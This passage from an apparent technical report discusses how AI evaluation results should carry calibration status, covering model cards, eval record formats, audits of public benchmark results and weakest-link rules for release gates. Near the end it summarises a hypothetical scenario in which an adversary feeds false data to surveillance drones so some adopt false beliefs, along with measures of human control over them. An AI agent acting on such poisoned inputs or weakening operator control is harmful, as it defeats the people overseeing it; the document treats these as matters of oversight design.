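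### Model cards

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card, a one- to two-page document with nine sections: model details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

The section on metrics should include two parts of a calibration status. The developer should explain how it estimated the variation in its results, for example with confidence intervals, and should state and justify any decision threshold the model uses. One of the paper's example cards, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, gives error rates by age and gender with 95% intervals. It uses a threshold of 0.5 because all four of the error rates it tracks lay between 4% and 14% at that threshold. Readers can judge whether that is a good reason, whereas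 xAI published no reason for either of its release limits.

Model cards depend on developers choosing to fill them in. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. Developers completed the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often. A card without the limitations and evaluation sections gives little information about calibration status. Hugging Face notes that when cards do report scores, these often come from the model's author instead of the wider community.

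Even a complete card is written for people to read. A language model can extract an interval or a caveat from it, but this adds another unchecked step between the test and the decision.

### What system cards disclose

The largest developers publish a longer document, the system card, with each major release. It has room to describe doubts about particular tests. In its card for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, Anthropic disclosed the changed answers in its staff survey. Such disclosures are candid, but developers word each one differently, and Anthropic left this one out of its risk report from the same month.

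McCaslin and colleagues (2025) tried to make such passages more uniform with *STREAM*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It sets out what developers should disclose about what a test measures, how they ran it and how the result informs decisions. The last item is close to a statement of which use the test is validated for. But STREAM reports are meant for human readers, so somebody would still have to convert them into machine-readable data before a gate could use them.

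### Hugging Face, CycloneDX and SPDX

Hugging Face stores evaluation results in small files beside each model. Its *Evaluation Results* describes the feature as a work in progress and requires only three entries for each result: the benchmark, the task within it and the value. Optional entries give the benchmark's version, the date, a link to the source and a free-text note on the set-up. The format has no entry for an uncertainty interval or a sample size.

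Two other formats come from software security, where companies keep inventories of the components in a product. CycloneDX, from the nonprofit OWASP, added model cards to its inventories in 2023. Each performance metric has fields for its type, its value, the slice of data it covers and the lower and upper bounds of a confidence interval. There is no field for the confidence level, so a reader cannot tell a 90% interval from a 99% one.

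SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard, gained an AI profile in 2024. The profile stores metrics and decision thresholds as name-value pairs, so the release gate's entries might read "harm rate: 4%" under metrics and "harm rate: 5%" under thresholds. It has a text field for limitations but no structured field for an uncertainty interval.

### Every Eval Ever

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed file format for a single result, along with a public database. By May 2026 the database held about 230,000 results, originally in 31 different formats, for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks.

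| Question | Field | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | `evaluator_relationship` | The model's developer, an outsider, both together, or other |
| Did the contributor run it or copy the result? | `source_type` | A test run, or documentation such as a paper or leaderboard |
| When? | `evaluation_timestamp` and `retrieved_timestamp` | The date of the test and the date of the record; only the second is compulsory |
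| With what settings? | `generation_config` | The randomness setting (temperature), the limit on answer length, the prompt template and any tools |
| What does the number mean? | `metric_config` | Whether lower is better, the scale, and the identity and instructions of any AI grader |
| How uncertain is it? | `uncertainty` | A standard error, an interval with its level and method, and the number of samples |
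| What were the individual answers? | `detailed_evaluation_results` | A link to a file of prompts, answers and scores |

Some of these fields explain differences between scores that would otherwise look like errors. LLaMA 65B, an older Meta model, has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The scores differ because they came from different harnesses, the programs that put the questions to the model and score its replies. Every Eval Ever records both scores and the harness used for each.

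Two programs can report different values of the same metric for identical runs. Perplexity, for example, measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. For Llama-2-7B, one program reported 5.47 and another 8.79 from the same total prediction error, because the first divided it by the number of tokens and the second by the number of words. A rule with a limit of 6 would accept the first figure and reject the second, so the record has to specify how the metric was calculated as well as its name.

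Individual answers can reveal faults that an average score hides. Batzner and colleagues re-ran 14 benchmarks on three older models and compared the new answers with published records. On one reasoning test, the published answers from the model Pythia were blank and had scored zero, while the new run produced text and scored slightly above zero. Without the individual answers, a reader would have taken the published zero as a measure of Pythia's reasoning. On another test, the two runs selected different examples despite following the same recipe.

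The format does not distinguish an average over several tests from a score on one test. In the *Review summary* (July 2026) from the EvalEval Coalition, the research group that runs Every Eval Ever, a contributor complained of having to guess which was which. At the release gate, an average over ten categories of harm would look just like the score for a single category.

Contributors have also used `evaluator_relationship` inconsistently. If a website republishes a developer's own score, the field could describe either the developer that ran the test or the website that supplied the number. An open proposal would base the field on who originally produced the score and list the website separately as the aggregator. That would suit a gate, which must account for who had an interest in the result.

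### Two marks called "verified"

Hugging Face displays a "verified" badge on a result if it carries a valid token showing that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service with Inspect AI, a harness from the UK AI Security Institute. This is good evidence that nobody typed in the number by hand. The EvalEval Coalition's *Get a verified checkmark* describes a different mark, which identifies the sender when an organisation submits results through its own Hugging Face account.

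Neither mark shows that a test is valid. A developer could run a test on the approved service with an AI grader that mistakes polite refusals for harmful answers, submit the result from the company account, and receive both marks. A test can only be validated for a stated use, and neither mark includes one. Names such as "run on our service" and "submitted by the developer" would be harder to misread than "verified".

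A result can also lose much of its status when it moves between the two systems. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a converter that copies the dataset, evaluation name, score and date, and adds a link to the original record. It does not copy the interval or the evaluator's relationship to the developer. A person can recover them by following the link, but a gate that reads only the Hugging Face file gets the score without them.

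Before submitting anything, the converter looks for existing scores on the same model and task, marks any conflict for review and waits for a person to confirm.

### Missing values and corrections

Contributors to Every Eval Ever are supposed to leave out any setting they don't know, rather than substitute a default. About 81% of the database's rows omit the platform that ran the model, and another 18% contain the word "unknown". A program has to treat the two the same way, although one contributor may have looked for the information and another may not have. In July 2026, the coalition's review still listed as undecided whether to use "unknown" for every kind of field. SPDX has a clearer convention for some of its questions, which accept "yes", "no" or "no assertion".

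Software can also replace a missing score with one that looks real. When Every Eval Ever's converter for one popular harness finds no numeric score for an answer, it records a score of 0 and marks the answer incorrect. On an exam, this makes the model look worse than it is. On a harm test where 0 means harmless, anyone who recalculated the harm rate from the individual answers would count every unscored answer as safe. If the release gate's grader had crashed on half of the 400 prompts, its 32 flags might have fallen to 16. The raw rate would then be 4%, and the model would pass.

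Dates have a similar problem. If a record gives no date, Hugging Face uses the date someone added the file, so a two-year-old score uploaded today looks new. Another Every Eval Ever converter uses the date it retrieved the result if it cannot find when the test ran. Any rule that rejects old evidence would need to distinguish observed dates from filled-in ones.

Every Eval Ever treats accepted records as immutable, because changing one would undermine any analysis that had used it. Batzner and colleagues propose that a contributor who finds an error should submit a new record, with `superseded_by` and `preceded_by` entries linking the old and new versions. A retracted record would stay in the database with a flag and a brief reason. If two parties dispute a result, both versions would remain visible and the maintainers would not choose between them.

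This procedure resembles the way hospitals handle withdrawn laboratory results, but nobody had used it when the paper appeared. The format's current version, 0.2.2, has no top-level field for a replacement or a retraction, and it rejects top-level fields that it doesn't define. A program would have to look for that information in the free-form details. It would also have to check the database again, because a copy made before the correction would not contain the link.

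### What the 96.5% counts

The EvalEval Coalition also built a public tool that combines Every Eval Ever's results with descriptions of benchmarks and models. In *Evaluation Cards*, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) used it to audit 101,955 results that 30 organisations reported for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks.

For reproducibility, the audit's unit was a triple of one model, one benchmark (or part of one) and one metric. Each triple r received a gap score:

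G(r) = 1 − Π present(f, r)

The product runs over the required fields f, and present(f, r) is 1 if the field has a value and 0 if not, so one empty field makes G equal to 1. Ordinary tests had two required fields, the temperature and the maximum answer length. Tests of AI agents also required the harness, the evaluation plan and its limits on time or messages. Of 50,461 triples, 48,698 (96.5%) had a gap.

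This standard is lenient, since a result could meet it without including the random seed or the hardware. The maximum length was missing from 95.6% of triples and the temperature from 93.9%. The plan and limits were missing from every agent test.

The figure measures what reached the database, which may be less than the evaluators published. A contributor who copied scores from a leaderboard may have omitted settings that were described in a paper. Some hosted models also don't let users set a temperature, so a blank temperature field may be correct. In a comparison of 180 model–benchmark pairs that both a developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' rows contained none of the basic fields, while the outsiders' rows contained 16.6% on average. Ghosh and colleagues take this as evidence that developers document their settings less well, but part of the difference could come from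 how the database obtained each kind of result.

Someone who receives only the record cannot repeat the test if the settings are blank, whatever the reason. The reason does affect the remedy, because developers need to publish more if they never disclosed the settings, while a better converter would be enough if the settings were lost in copying.

### Why median completeness was 10.7%

Documentation completeness concerns the benchmark, not any particular score. Ghosh and colleagues checked 28 fields for each benchmark b, covering matters such as its purpose, data, scoring and limitations, and took the average:

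C(b) = (1/28) × Σ s(f, b)

Most fields score 0 or 1. A field with several parts scores the share of parts that have a value, so two out of four gives 0.5. The median score across the 635 benchmarks was 10.7%, equivalent to three complete fields out of 28.

Most of those fields come from benchmark cards, which a separate program compiles from papers and online repositories. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching card. The other 424 had little chance of a high score, however well their authors had documented them elsewhere. Because they make up two-thirds of the list, they largely determine the median. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a card averaged 93%, compared with 11% for those without. The 10.7% therefore mostly reflects how few benchmarks had a card in this system, and is weak evidence of how well their authors documented them.

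No benchmark could score more than 93%, because two of the 28 fields were empty for all of them. One is for a link to a plan published before the test. The other, `lifecycle_status`, records whether the benchmark is still maintained or has been replaced, and is among the closest things in the scheme to an expiry condition.

Ghosh and colleagues stress that a high score doesn't make a benchmark suitable for a decision. They avoid grades and pass marks because they worry that developers will present complete documentation as proof of a rigorous test.

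The meaning of the completeness score has already shifted within the project. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* explains completeness as whether anyone evaluated the relevant risk areas. The paper defines it as how many fields describe a benchmark, so a model could have perfect documentation for its mathematics tests and no safety tests. Similarly, the tool's plain-language summary can report a missing temperature or length limit as missing documentation of how the model was prompted, although the prompt is a separate field. Both cases change the meaning of a calibration status, which Xia and colleagues would call semantic drift.

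The guide for policymakers is more careful elsewhere. It describes a company's score as an unaudited claim and warns readers not to treat a blank as a low score or as evidence of safety.

### How often outsiders reported and disagreed

The audit found 49,865 combinations of model and benchmark with at least one result. For 98.2% of these combinations, only one party had reported results, which leaves about 900 with results from more than one party.

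To test for disagreement, Ghosh and colleagues took the highest and lowest scores that different parties had reported for the same model, benchmark and metric. They flagged a divergence if

(highest − lowest) / (maximum possible − minimum possible) > 0.05

On a percentage scale, this means a gap of more than 5 points. The test flagged 94 of 181 groups of scores, or 51.9%. The paper also reports divergence in 7.2% of the combinations with several reporters, or about 65 of the 900. The two figures are compatible because they have different denominators. Most of the 900 combinations apparently had no pair of scores that the test could compare, and they count as agreeing in the lower figure.

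The 181 groups that the paper calls "multi-organization" probably include only cases where both the developer and an outsider reported scores. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 166 models had scores from two or more organisations. If all of these counted, the other 634 benchmarks together would account for almost none of the 181 groups. The paper's formula also defines parties by their relationship to the developer, so two outside organisations would count as one party. If so, developers' and outsiders' scores differed by more than 5 points in about half the cases where both had reported.

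In a broader comparison of seven sources for MMLU-Pro, shown in a screenshot of the tool, the sources disagreed at a similar rate, on 82 of 172 models (48%). QwQ-32B scored 76.4% in one source and 12.0% in another. A gap that large for the same model points to different scoring methods or a failed run.

These rates don't show how often published scores are wrong in general, because the sample is small and organisations tend to repeat popular tests. Some disagreements may also come from the tool confusing one benchmark with another. In a manual check, it correctly identified which names referred to the same thing for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks.

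The 5-point rule also doesn't account for the size of the test. On a test with 30 questions, getting two more right raises the score by 6.7 points, so chance alone could trigger a flag. The rule is too lenient for rare harms. If a developer reported a harm rate of 3% and an outsider reported 7%, the results would fall on opposite sides of the release gate's 5% limit, but the tool would not flag the 4-point difference. The tool should report whether a disagreement could change the gate's decision.

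Results that came only from developers were most common for agent tests (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). This is encouraging for public safety benchmarks, but it is weak evidence about the private tests that developers often use for release decisions, since outsiders usually cannot run those.

### Why sample size was present in 30% of rows

The figure for sample size is a macro-average calculated from Every Eval Ever's own data. For each of the 31 formats, Batzner and colleagues calculated the share of rows that included the number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate, then averaged the 31 shares with equal weight. If one format had 900 rows, all missing the number, and another had 100 rows, all including it, the macro-average would be 50% although only 10% of all rows had it.

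The difference matters in this database because a single contributor, alphaXiv, supplied 71% of the rows. For the platform that ran the model, the macro-average was 27%, but over 98% of all rows left the platform out or marked it unknown. The 30% for sample size is therefore evidence about how the formats differ, not the chance that a randomly chosen row gives the sample size.

By the same measure, 100% of rows included the model's name and 96% included the source of the test data, but only 23% included the temperature, and 23% the maximum length. Formats consistently include the information that identifies a score, but often omit details a reader would need to judge it.

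### A record for the release gate

In Every Eval Ever's format, the main parts of the release gate's corrected result would look like this:

```json
{
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Example Lab",
    "evaluator_relationship": "first_party"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "harm_test_400",
    "metric_config": {
      "metric_name": "Harm rate, corrected for grader error",
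      "lower_is_better": true,
      "score_type": "continuous",
      "min_score": 0,
      "max_score": 1
    },
    "score_details": {
      "score": 0.04,
      "uncertainty": {
        "standard_error": { "value": 0.033 },
        "confidence_interval": {
          "lower": 0, "upper": 0.10, "confidence_level": 0.95
        },
        "num_samples": 400
      },
      "details": {
        "grader_sensitivity": "80 of 100",
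        "grader_specificity": "95 of 100"
      }
    }
  }]
}
```

The full record would also name the model, the harness and the source of the prompts. The developer can add the raw 8% as a second result and describe the grader and its instructions in the fields for AI graders. This is much better than passing only the 4% to the gate, because a program can detect that the interval includes the 5% limit.

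The grader's error rates have no fields of their own, so they appear as text under `details`. This makes `num_samples` misleading, because it counts only the 400 prompts, while most of the uncertainty comes from the 100 harmless answers used to test the grader. A reader who saw only the 400 might add more prompts, which would do little to reduce the uncertainty.

Drupal's *The portable JSON Schemas* describes formats for testing AI features in Drupal, a program for building websites. One format covers AI graders and lists calibration along with the type of score. A shared calibration entry like this would be a natural place to record the grader's sensitivity, specificity and labelled sample.

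Four other parts of the calibration status have no suitable field in any of the main formats, although some have a partial substitute.

| Part of the status | Every Eval Ever | Hugging Face | CycloneDX | SPDX AI profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use for which the score is validated | None | None | The model's use cases, as text | The model's application, as text |
| Validity range | None | None | The slice of data for each metric; the model's limitations, as text | The model's limitations, as text |
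| Expiry | None | None | An expiry date for evidence, outside the model card | A date for reassessing the whole model |
| Basis of the threshold | None | None | None | The threshold, without a reason |

The missing information concerns the test, but most of the substitutes describe the model. A well-written list of use cases for a customer service model, for example, doesn't show whether the harm test was validated for deciding the model's release. The benchmark cards behind the completeness score come somewhat closer, since they record a test's purpose, limitations and unsuitable uses. But they describe what the test's developers intended, and those intended uses may not have been validated.

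CycloneDX offers the best workaround. Its separate attestations section, added in 2024, lets an organisation state a claim, give its reasoning, attach evidence with an expiry date and record whether the assessor was external. A developer could use it to claim that the grader is valid for release decisions on short English answers. But the developer would have to define that requirement itself, and another company's software would not be set up to look for it.

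Evaluation Cards leaves out whether a score is good enough for a particular use on purpose, because the answer depends on the jurisdiction and the application. That is reasonable for a public database whose records serve many purposes. The developer's own gate has one purpose, so its record can be more specific. Under `details`, where Every Eval Ever accepts any named text, the developer could add:

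```json
"validated_use": "none; not yet validated for release decisions",
"validity_range": "short answers in English",
"expires_when": "the grader, its instructions or the prompts change",
"threshold_basis": "policy choice; no reasons recorded"
```

These entries would pass the format's checks today. Only programs written to recognise the four names could act on them, so organisations that exchange results would have to agree on the names and on what each entry may contain.

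### Empty fields and automatic extraction

An obvious objection to adding four fields is that these formats are already mostly empty. Ghosh and colleagues argue that manual forms duplicate work developers have already done for model and system cards, and that earlier forms did not catch on. The two empty fields in their audit support the point, because neither automatic source supplies them. But the tool was new, so this is weak evidence about what developers will do in the long run.

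Requiring a field doesn't solve the problem either. Every Eval Ever requires the name and version of the harness, but contributors who don't know them may write "unknown". The record for a GPT-4o result from HELM, a widely used harness, lists the harness version as "unknown". This is better than a blank because a gate can reject it, but it adds no information about the test.

Both projects therefore extract information automatically from existing sources. Every Eval Ever's converters read a harness's log files, so nobody has to retype the temperature or the length limit. A language model writes the benchmark cards from papers and repositories, and each section of a card can list the source and evidence for its entries. A second program flags statements that the sources may not support. It checks whether an entry is accurate, but not whether the entry leaves out something more important.

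Extraction worked very well for MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with good published sources, and filled 26 of the 28 documentation fields on its card. But 4,975 of the benchmark's 5,079 results, or 98%, lack a basic setting. Extraction can't recover a setting that nobody recorded or that was missing from the source the software read.

Extraction also produces errors that look like ordinary data. For the audit, a language model sorted benchmarks into subjects using only their names. It filed JudgeBench, a test of AI graders, under law, and a website of model statistics under mathematics. Reviewers were able to change 17 of the 635 entries because they knew the benchmarks, but an organisation that processes thousands of unfamiliar records may lack that knowledge.

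The objection is strongest for fields where people have to copy in information that a computer already stores. Software should fill in the model version, settings, dates, sample sizes and grader instructions when the test runs, since that is when the information is certain to exist. Extraction is a useful second choice for older results, as long as the record marks those entries as extracted.

The four missing parts of the status are different because somebody has to decide them. No program can find the reason for the 5% limit if the person who set it never wrote the reason down, and a language model asked for one would probably invent a plausible one. An empty field may be the most accurate record available for these parts, and it shows the developer which questions are still open before the release.

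## Rules for combining and revising status along a chain of decisions

A record can hold the status of one number, but a release decision depends on several inputs, including the prompts, the grader and the limit. The developer therefore needs a rule for deriving the decision's status from its inputs, and a procedure for revising that status when an input changes. If the rule is simple enough, programs can apply it at every handoff and pass the result along with the number.

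### The weakest-link rule

A minimal scheme has four levels:

| Level | Status | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Validated for this use | Evidence shows that the number is fit for the present decision and conditions |
| 2 | Validated for another use | Evidence exists, but for a different decision, product or population |
| 1 | Provisional | People use the number although nobody has validated it for any use |
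| 0 | Unknown or expired | There is no record, or the record has passed its expiry condition |

A number at level 2 is also a provisional parameter in the broad sense, but it gets its own level because some evidence supports it. The weakest-link rule gives a result the lowest level among everything it depends on:

S(result) = min[ S(x₁), …, S(xₙ), S(f) ]

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs and f is the method that combines them. The method needs its own status because a flawed method can produce a bad result from good inputs. For example, METR's time horizon estimates were too long for a while because of a mistake in the fitting code, not in the test results.

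Under this rule, no calculation can raise a status. A script that averages, rounds or reformats a provisional score produces another provisional score. This prevents one form of confidence laundering. Using the same input twice does not lower the status further, and the order in which programs combine the inputs does not affect it.

The ranking is a chosen parameter, and parts of it are debatable. An expired validation may be better evidence than none, but a program cannot determine how much of its value remains, so the scheme treats it as unknown. A prompt set validated for a very different product may be less useful than an untested one written for this release.

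Because the level depends on the use, a program should store the validated use, the range and the expiry condition, and work out the level each time it uses the number. A grader at level 3 for comparing versions of a model then drops to level 2 when a release gate uses its scores, so the program catches the role mismatch automatically.

### What status reaches the release decision

Suppose the developer in the running example plans to release its model in Korea. Another team validated its 400 prompts for an English-language product, and the developer has translated them. It has tested the grader only on English answers. The correction for grader error is a standard formula, so it can count as level 3.

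| Input | Level | Event that may raise it to level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt set | 2, validated for another use | Someone compares the prompts with what Korean users ask and finds that they cover it |
| Grader and its error rates | 1, provisional | People label a sample of this model's Korean answers, and the grader's error rates on them prove good enough for a release decision |
| 5% limit | 1, provisional | The responsible committee approves the limit for this release, with reasons and a review date |

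The flagged rate depends on the prompts and the grader, so its level is min(2, 1) = 1. The corrected rate is also at level 1, as is the decision made by comparing it with the limit. The gate should therefore report "pass, provisional".

If the developer now has people label Korean answers and the grader does well, the corrected rate rises to level 2. The decision stays at level 1 because nobody has recorded reasons for the limit. Once the committee records them, the decision rises to level 2, and only the comparison with Korean users' requests can take it to level 3. The status should therefore name the inputs that keep it from rising, such as "provisional: grader, limit". Without these names, a team might pay for the labelling and be surprised that the final status did not change.

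For the limit, level 3 means that the right people approved it for this purpose and explained why. Time alone cannot raise the grader's level. A year of use without complaints counts as a check only if somebody compared the grader's verdicts with correct labels or later outcomes.

### Denning's lattice and taint tracking

Computer security researchers worked out rules of this kind for secrets. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, assigned every file or variable to a security class and defined an operator, ⊕, that gives the class of any result computed from two others. If the classes form a single ranking, from unclassified up to top secret, the operator takes the higher one:

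Aᵢ ⊕ Aⱼ = A_max(i, j)

A report that combines a secret figure with an unclassified one is secret, because classification takes the maximum of the two levels. The weakest-link rule takes a minimum only because its best status has the highest number. If that numbering were reversed, the two formulas would be identical. Both rules also restrict where a value may go, so a secret figure may not enter an unclassified file, and a provisional score may not enter a gate that requires validated inputs.

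Denning also showed that information can pass through a condition without being copied. Suppose the gate's code starts with `release = no` and changes it to `release = yes` if the corrected rate is at most 5%. The variable `release` only receives the constants "no" and "yes", so software that tracks only copies and calculations would miss that the decision depends on a provisional input. The same problem arises when the rate is above 5%, because the unchanged "no" also depends on the rate.

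Denning calls this an implicit flow and describes Fenton's solution, an abstract computer called the Data Mark Machine. The machine gives a class to the program's current position. When the program enters a conditional, the machine combines this class with the condition's class and applies the result to every assignment inside. It restores the old class when the program leaves the conditional. A gate is a conditional, so any system that tracks calibration status needs a similar mechanism.

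The model's rule for constants does not carry over to the status scheme. Denning allows constants in the lowest security class, which makes sense for secrets because an ordinary constant reveals nothing confidential. The equivalent in the status scheme would give every constant the best status, including a 5% limit that a programmer typed into the code as `0.05`. Limits therefore have to be named inputs with their own records.

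Programmers use a two-level version of the same idea, called taint tracking, to protect software from attacks. The software marks data from outside, such as text typed into a web form, along with everything computed from it. It blocks marked data from sensitive operations, such as system commands, until the program has checked it. In the programming language Perl, a program can clear the mark by matching the text against a pattern, but Perl does not check whether the pattern is strict enough. Status upgrades have the same weakness, because software can require somebody to record a validation before a number moves to level 3 but cannot check whether the validation was any good.

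AI agents make it harder to establish what a result depends on. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) argue that rules for agents should apply to the whole sequence of steps, because a database read and an external email may each be harmless alone, but sending the email after the read may leak confidential data. Their framework is conceptual and they report no experiments, but the same reasoning applies to status. An agent may base a recommendation on a provisional figure it read ten steps earlier. Unlike a formula, which lists its inputs, a language model may draw on anything in its context, so a cautious tracker has to treat everything the model has read as an input.

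### A data type that carries doubt

A flag may have no effect if programs can ignore it. Microsoft's Windows Phone gave apps an error estimate with each location. Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley (2014), in *Uncertain〈T〉*, surveyed 100 leading Windows Phone apps and found that 22 used location. Only one of these, from Pizza Hut, acted on the error estimate.

Their remedy was a data type, Uncertain〈T〉, in which a variable holds a probability distribution instead of a single value. T stands for the ordinary type, such as a number. An expert who writes a location library supplies the distribution, and other programmers write formulas much as before. The type carries the uncertainty through each calculation and tracks variables that appear more than once, so it does not treat one error as two independent ones.

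Their main example computes walking speed from two locations measured a second apart. Phone GPS gave each location a 95% error of 4 metres at best. Two independent errors of that size combine to about 4 × √2 = 5.7 metres, which over one second is an error of 12.7 mph, several times walking pace. In one recording, a walker's average measured speed was a plausible 3.5 mph, but individual readings reached 30, 33 and 59 mph.

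With the new type, the comparison `Speed > 4` gives a probability instead of yes or no. In an ordinary `if` statement, the comparison means "more likely than not". A programmer can also require stronger evidence. The example app tells users to speed up only if `(Speed < 4).Pr(0.9)` holds, meaning there is at least a 90% chance that they are walking slower than 4 mph. The software draws random samples from the inputs until a statistical test gives a clear answer or it reaches a maximum number of samples. Sometimes neither "faster" nor "slower" has enough support, and the program takes neither branch.

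Bornholt and colleagues tested the type on several decisions:

| Decision | Ordinary comparison | With Uncertain〈T〉 |
|---|---|---|
| Is a walker moving faster than 7 mph? (15-minute walk) | Yes, for 30 seconds | Yes, for 4 seconds |
| Does a pixel lie on an edge in an image? | 36% of reported edges false; no real edges missed | 1% false; 29% of real edges missed, when the program required 80% probability |
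| Does a cell live or die in a simulation with noisy sensors? | 8% of decisions wrong | Fewer wrong at every noise level tested |

They also calculated that a driver doing 57 mph in a 60 mph zone would have a 32% chance of a ticket if the police relied on a GPS speed with the same 4-metre accuracy. The edge detector shows how a gate can magnify a small error. A neural network estimated how sharply brightness changed at each pixel, with an average error of only 3.4%, but when that estimate was compared with a fixed threshold, more than a third of the reported edges were false.

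Part of the improvement in the simulation came from reading each noisy sensor several times. Repeated readings help only when the errors are random, so they would not correct an AI grader's systematic mistakes. The researchers wrote the test programs themselves, so the results do not show how well ordinary programmers would use the type.

Uncertain〈T〉 needs an error distribution, and nobody can supply one for the grader's mistakes in Korean. But a similar type could hold a value, its interval and its status, and let a gate read the bare number only if the programmer had stated the lowest acceptable level. The interval and status would then reach the gate with the score. EnerJ, a precedent that the Uncertain〈T〉 paper cites, uses types to separate exact from approximate data and control how they mix.

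### Reopening decisions when an input changes

Lineage is the record of which inputs and steps produced a result. In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, a web standards body, published PROV, a general format for recording lineage. PROV describes entities (such as a score or a dataset), activities (such as a grading run) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible). Links record that an activity used or generated an entity, or that one entity derives from another. A program can follow the links backwards from a decision to its inputs, or forwards from a faulty input to every decision that relied on it. A laboratory traces forwards in the same way to find the samples it weighed on a faulty balance.

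With such records, a developer could combine and revise status as follows:

1. When a program produces a result, store the identity and version of every input, including limits, conditions and the code itself.
2. Work out each input's level for the present use, give the result the lowest one, and list the inputs responsible.
3. When someone corrects, withdraws or validates an input, save a new version, link it to the old one, and keep both.
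4. Follow the links forwards from the old version to find every result that depended on it.
5. Recalculate the value and status of each result in order, starting with those closest to the changed input. Stop along any branch where neither has changed.
6. Reopen a decision if its outcome has changed or its status has fallen below what the gate requires. Record the other changes without reopening anything.

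Suppose the developer has used the grader on three models when it finds that the log has the wrong verdict for two of the answers labelled "harmless". The grader had cleared 97 of the 100 harmless answers, not 95.

| Model | Flagged rate | Corrected rate before | Corrected rate after | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from the running example | 8% | 4.0%, pass | 6.5%, fail | Reopen |
| B | 6% | 1.3%, pass | 3.9%, pass | Record the new rate |
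| C | 12% | 9.3%, fail | 11.7%, fail | Record the new rate |

The harm rates rise because a grader with fewer false alarms must have been right about more of its flags. The search finds three decisions but sends only one back to people. If the developer had instead lost confidence in all the labels, it would have no new rate to calculate, and the grader's status would fall to level 0. Any gate that requires a higher level would then have to reopen its decision, even though no number had changed.

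*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar repair in a proposed system for controlling military AI agents. In a hypothetical scenario, an adversary feeds false sensor data to a group of eight surveillance drones, and three adopt a false belief about a target. The commander resets the assessments that one resistant drone derived from the bad source, and the drone rebuilds them from verified sources. An audit also flags the source for the whole group. The scenario illustrates how lineage could limit a correction to the affected conclusions, but it is not evidence that the system works.

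Lineage covers only what somebody recorded. If a manager reads the 4% in a PDF and promises a customer that the model is safe, no link connects the promise to the grader. Developers can reduce this problem by requiring release approvers to cite a result's identifier, but they cannot trace every informal use. Reopening a decision does not undo it, particularly if the developer has already published the model's weights.

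### When nearly everything is provisional

A practical problem with the weakest-link rule is that long chains almost always contain a weak link. If each input independently has a 90% chance of being at level 3, a decision with 10 inputs has a 35% chance of reaching level 3, and one with 20 has a 12% chance. The reproducibility score in the audit of public AI evaluations worked like a two-level version of the rule. A single missing setting counted as a gap, and 96.5% of results had a gap.

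Such a flag may be accurate, but it cannot help a reviewer choose which of a hundred provisional releases to examine first. It also gives teams a reason to relabel weak inputs as validated, because improving one input rarely changes the final status.

The rule also hides how many inputs are weak. Sahoo's system scores human control over the drones as the lowest of six measures. At the worst moment in the scenario, agreement between the drones' beliefs and the operator's falls to 0.58, and the measure of how well corrections work falls from 0.90 to 0.67. The score would have been 0.58 even if the second measure had stayed at 0.90, although Sahoo writes that the score captured the compound effect.

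One fix is to keep a separate flag for each kind of weakness. Denning's model allows for this too, because a class can be a set of properties instead of a rank. In one example, data that combines medical and financial records may go only to places cleared for both. A decision's status would likewise include every flag on its inputs, so the Korean release would have three: "prompts validated for another product", "grader untested in Korean" and "no reasons recorded for limit". Another release might have only the last flag. Both releases are provisional under the weakest-link rule, but the flags let a reviewer see that the Korean release has two more problems.

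Sets of flags cannot always be ranked. If one release has an untested grader and another has an unexplained limit, neither set contains the other, so neither release ranks as worse. This avoids a false comparison, but someone has to decide how a gate should treat each flag, and six yes-or-no flags have 64 possible combinations.

Another repair is to show a flag only if the input could change the decision. In the decision-flip analysis of the original release gate, no plausible value of the grader's sensitivity could turn the pass into a fail, but a small error in specificity could. The gate could therefore drop the sensitivity flag. That analysis used ranges measured on English answers, so its conclusion does not carry over to Korean ones. If an input has no trustworthy range, the developer can safely ignore its flag only when every possible value leads to the same decision.

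The weakest-link rule can understate the status of a block when a gate requires a model to pass several tests, as many gates do. Suppose a model fails a validated security test and also takes a provisional harm test. The release stays blocked whatever the harm test shows, yet the rule marks the block as provisional. A better rule for such gates gives a pass the lowest status among all the tests, and a fail the highest status among the tests the model failed. Denning's model uses the same operator for every calculation, although Denning notes that a suitable set of processes can simulate an operator that varies with the calculation.

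The two repairs work well together. The record should keep all the flags, since an input that cannot change the current decision may change a later one. The gate and its human reviewers need only the flags that could change the decision in front of them.

### Weak evidence that adds up

Taking the minimum can also understate the combined strength of several weak pieces of evidence. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing each of three tests. If the tests fail independently, it has only a 2.7% chance of passing all three. The weakest-link rule would give three passes the same status as one.

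The calculation depends heavily on whether the tests fail independently. If all three use the same AI grader, they may miss the same dangerous models, and the chance that a dangerous model passes all three could be as high as 30%. Without knowing how the failures overlap, the developer can say only that the chance is between 0% and 30%. The record should therefore list any claim of independence as an input with its own status. The developer could be more confident in the combined result after showing, for example, that different graders or human reviewers make different mistakes on the same answers.

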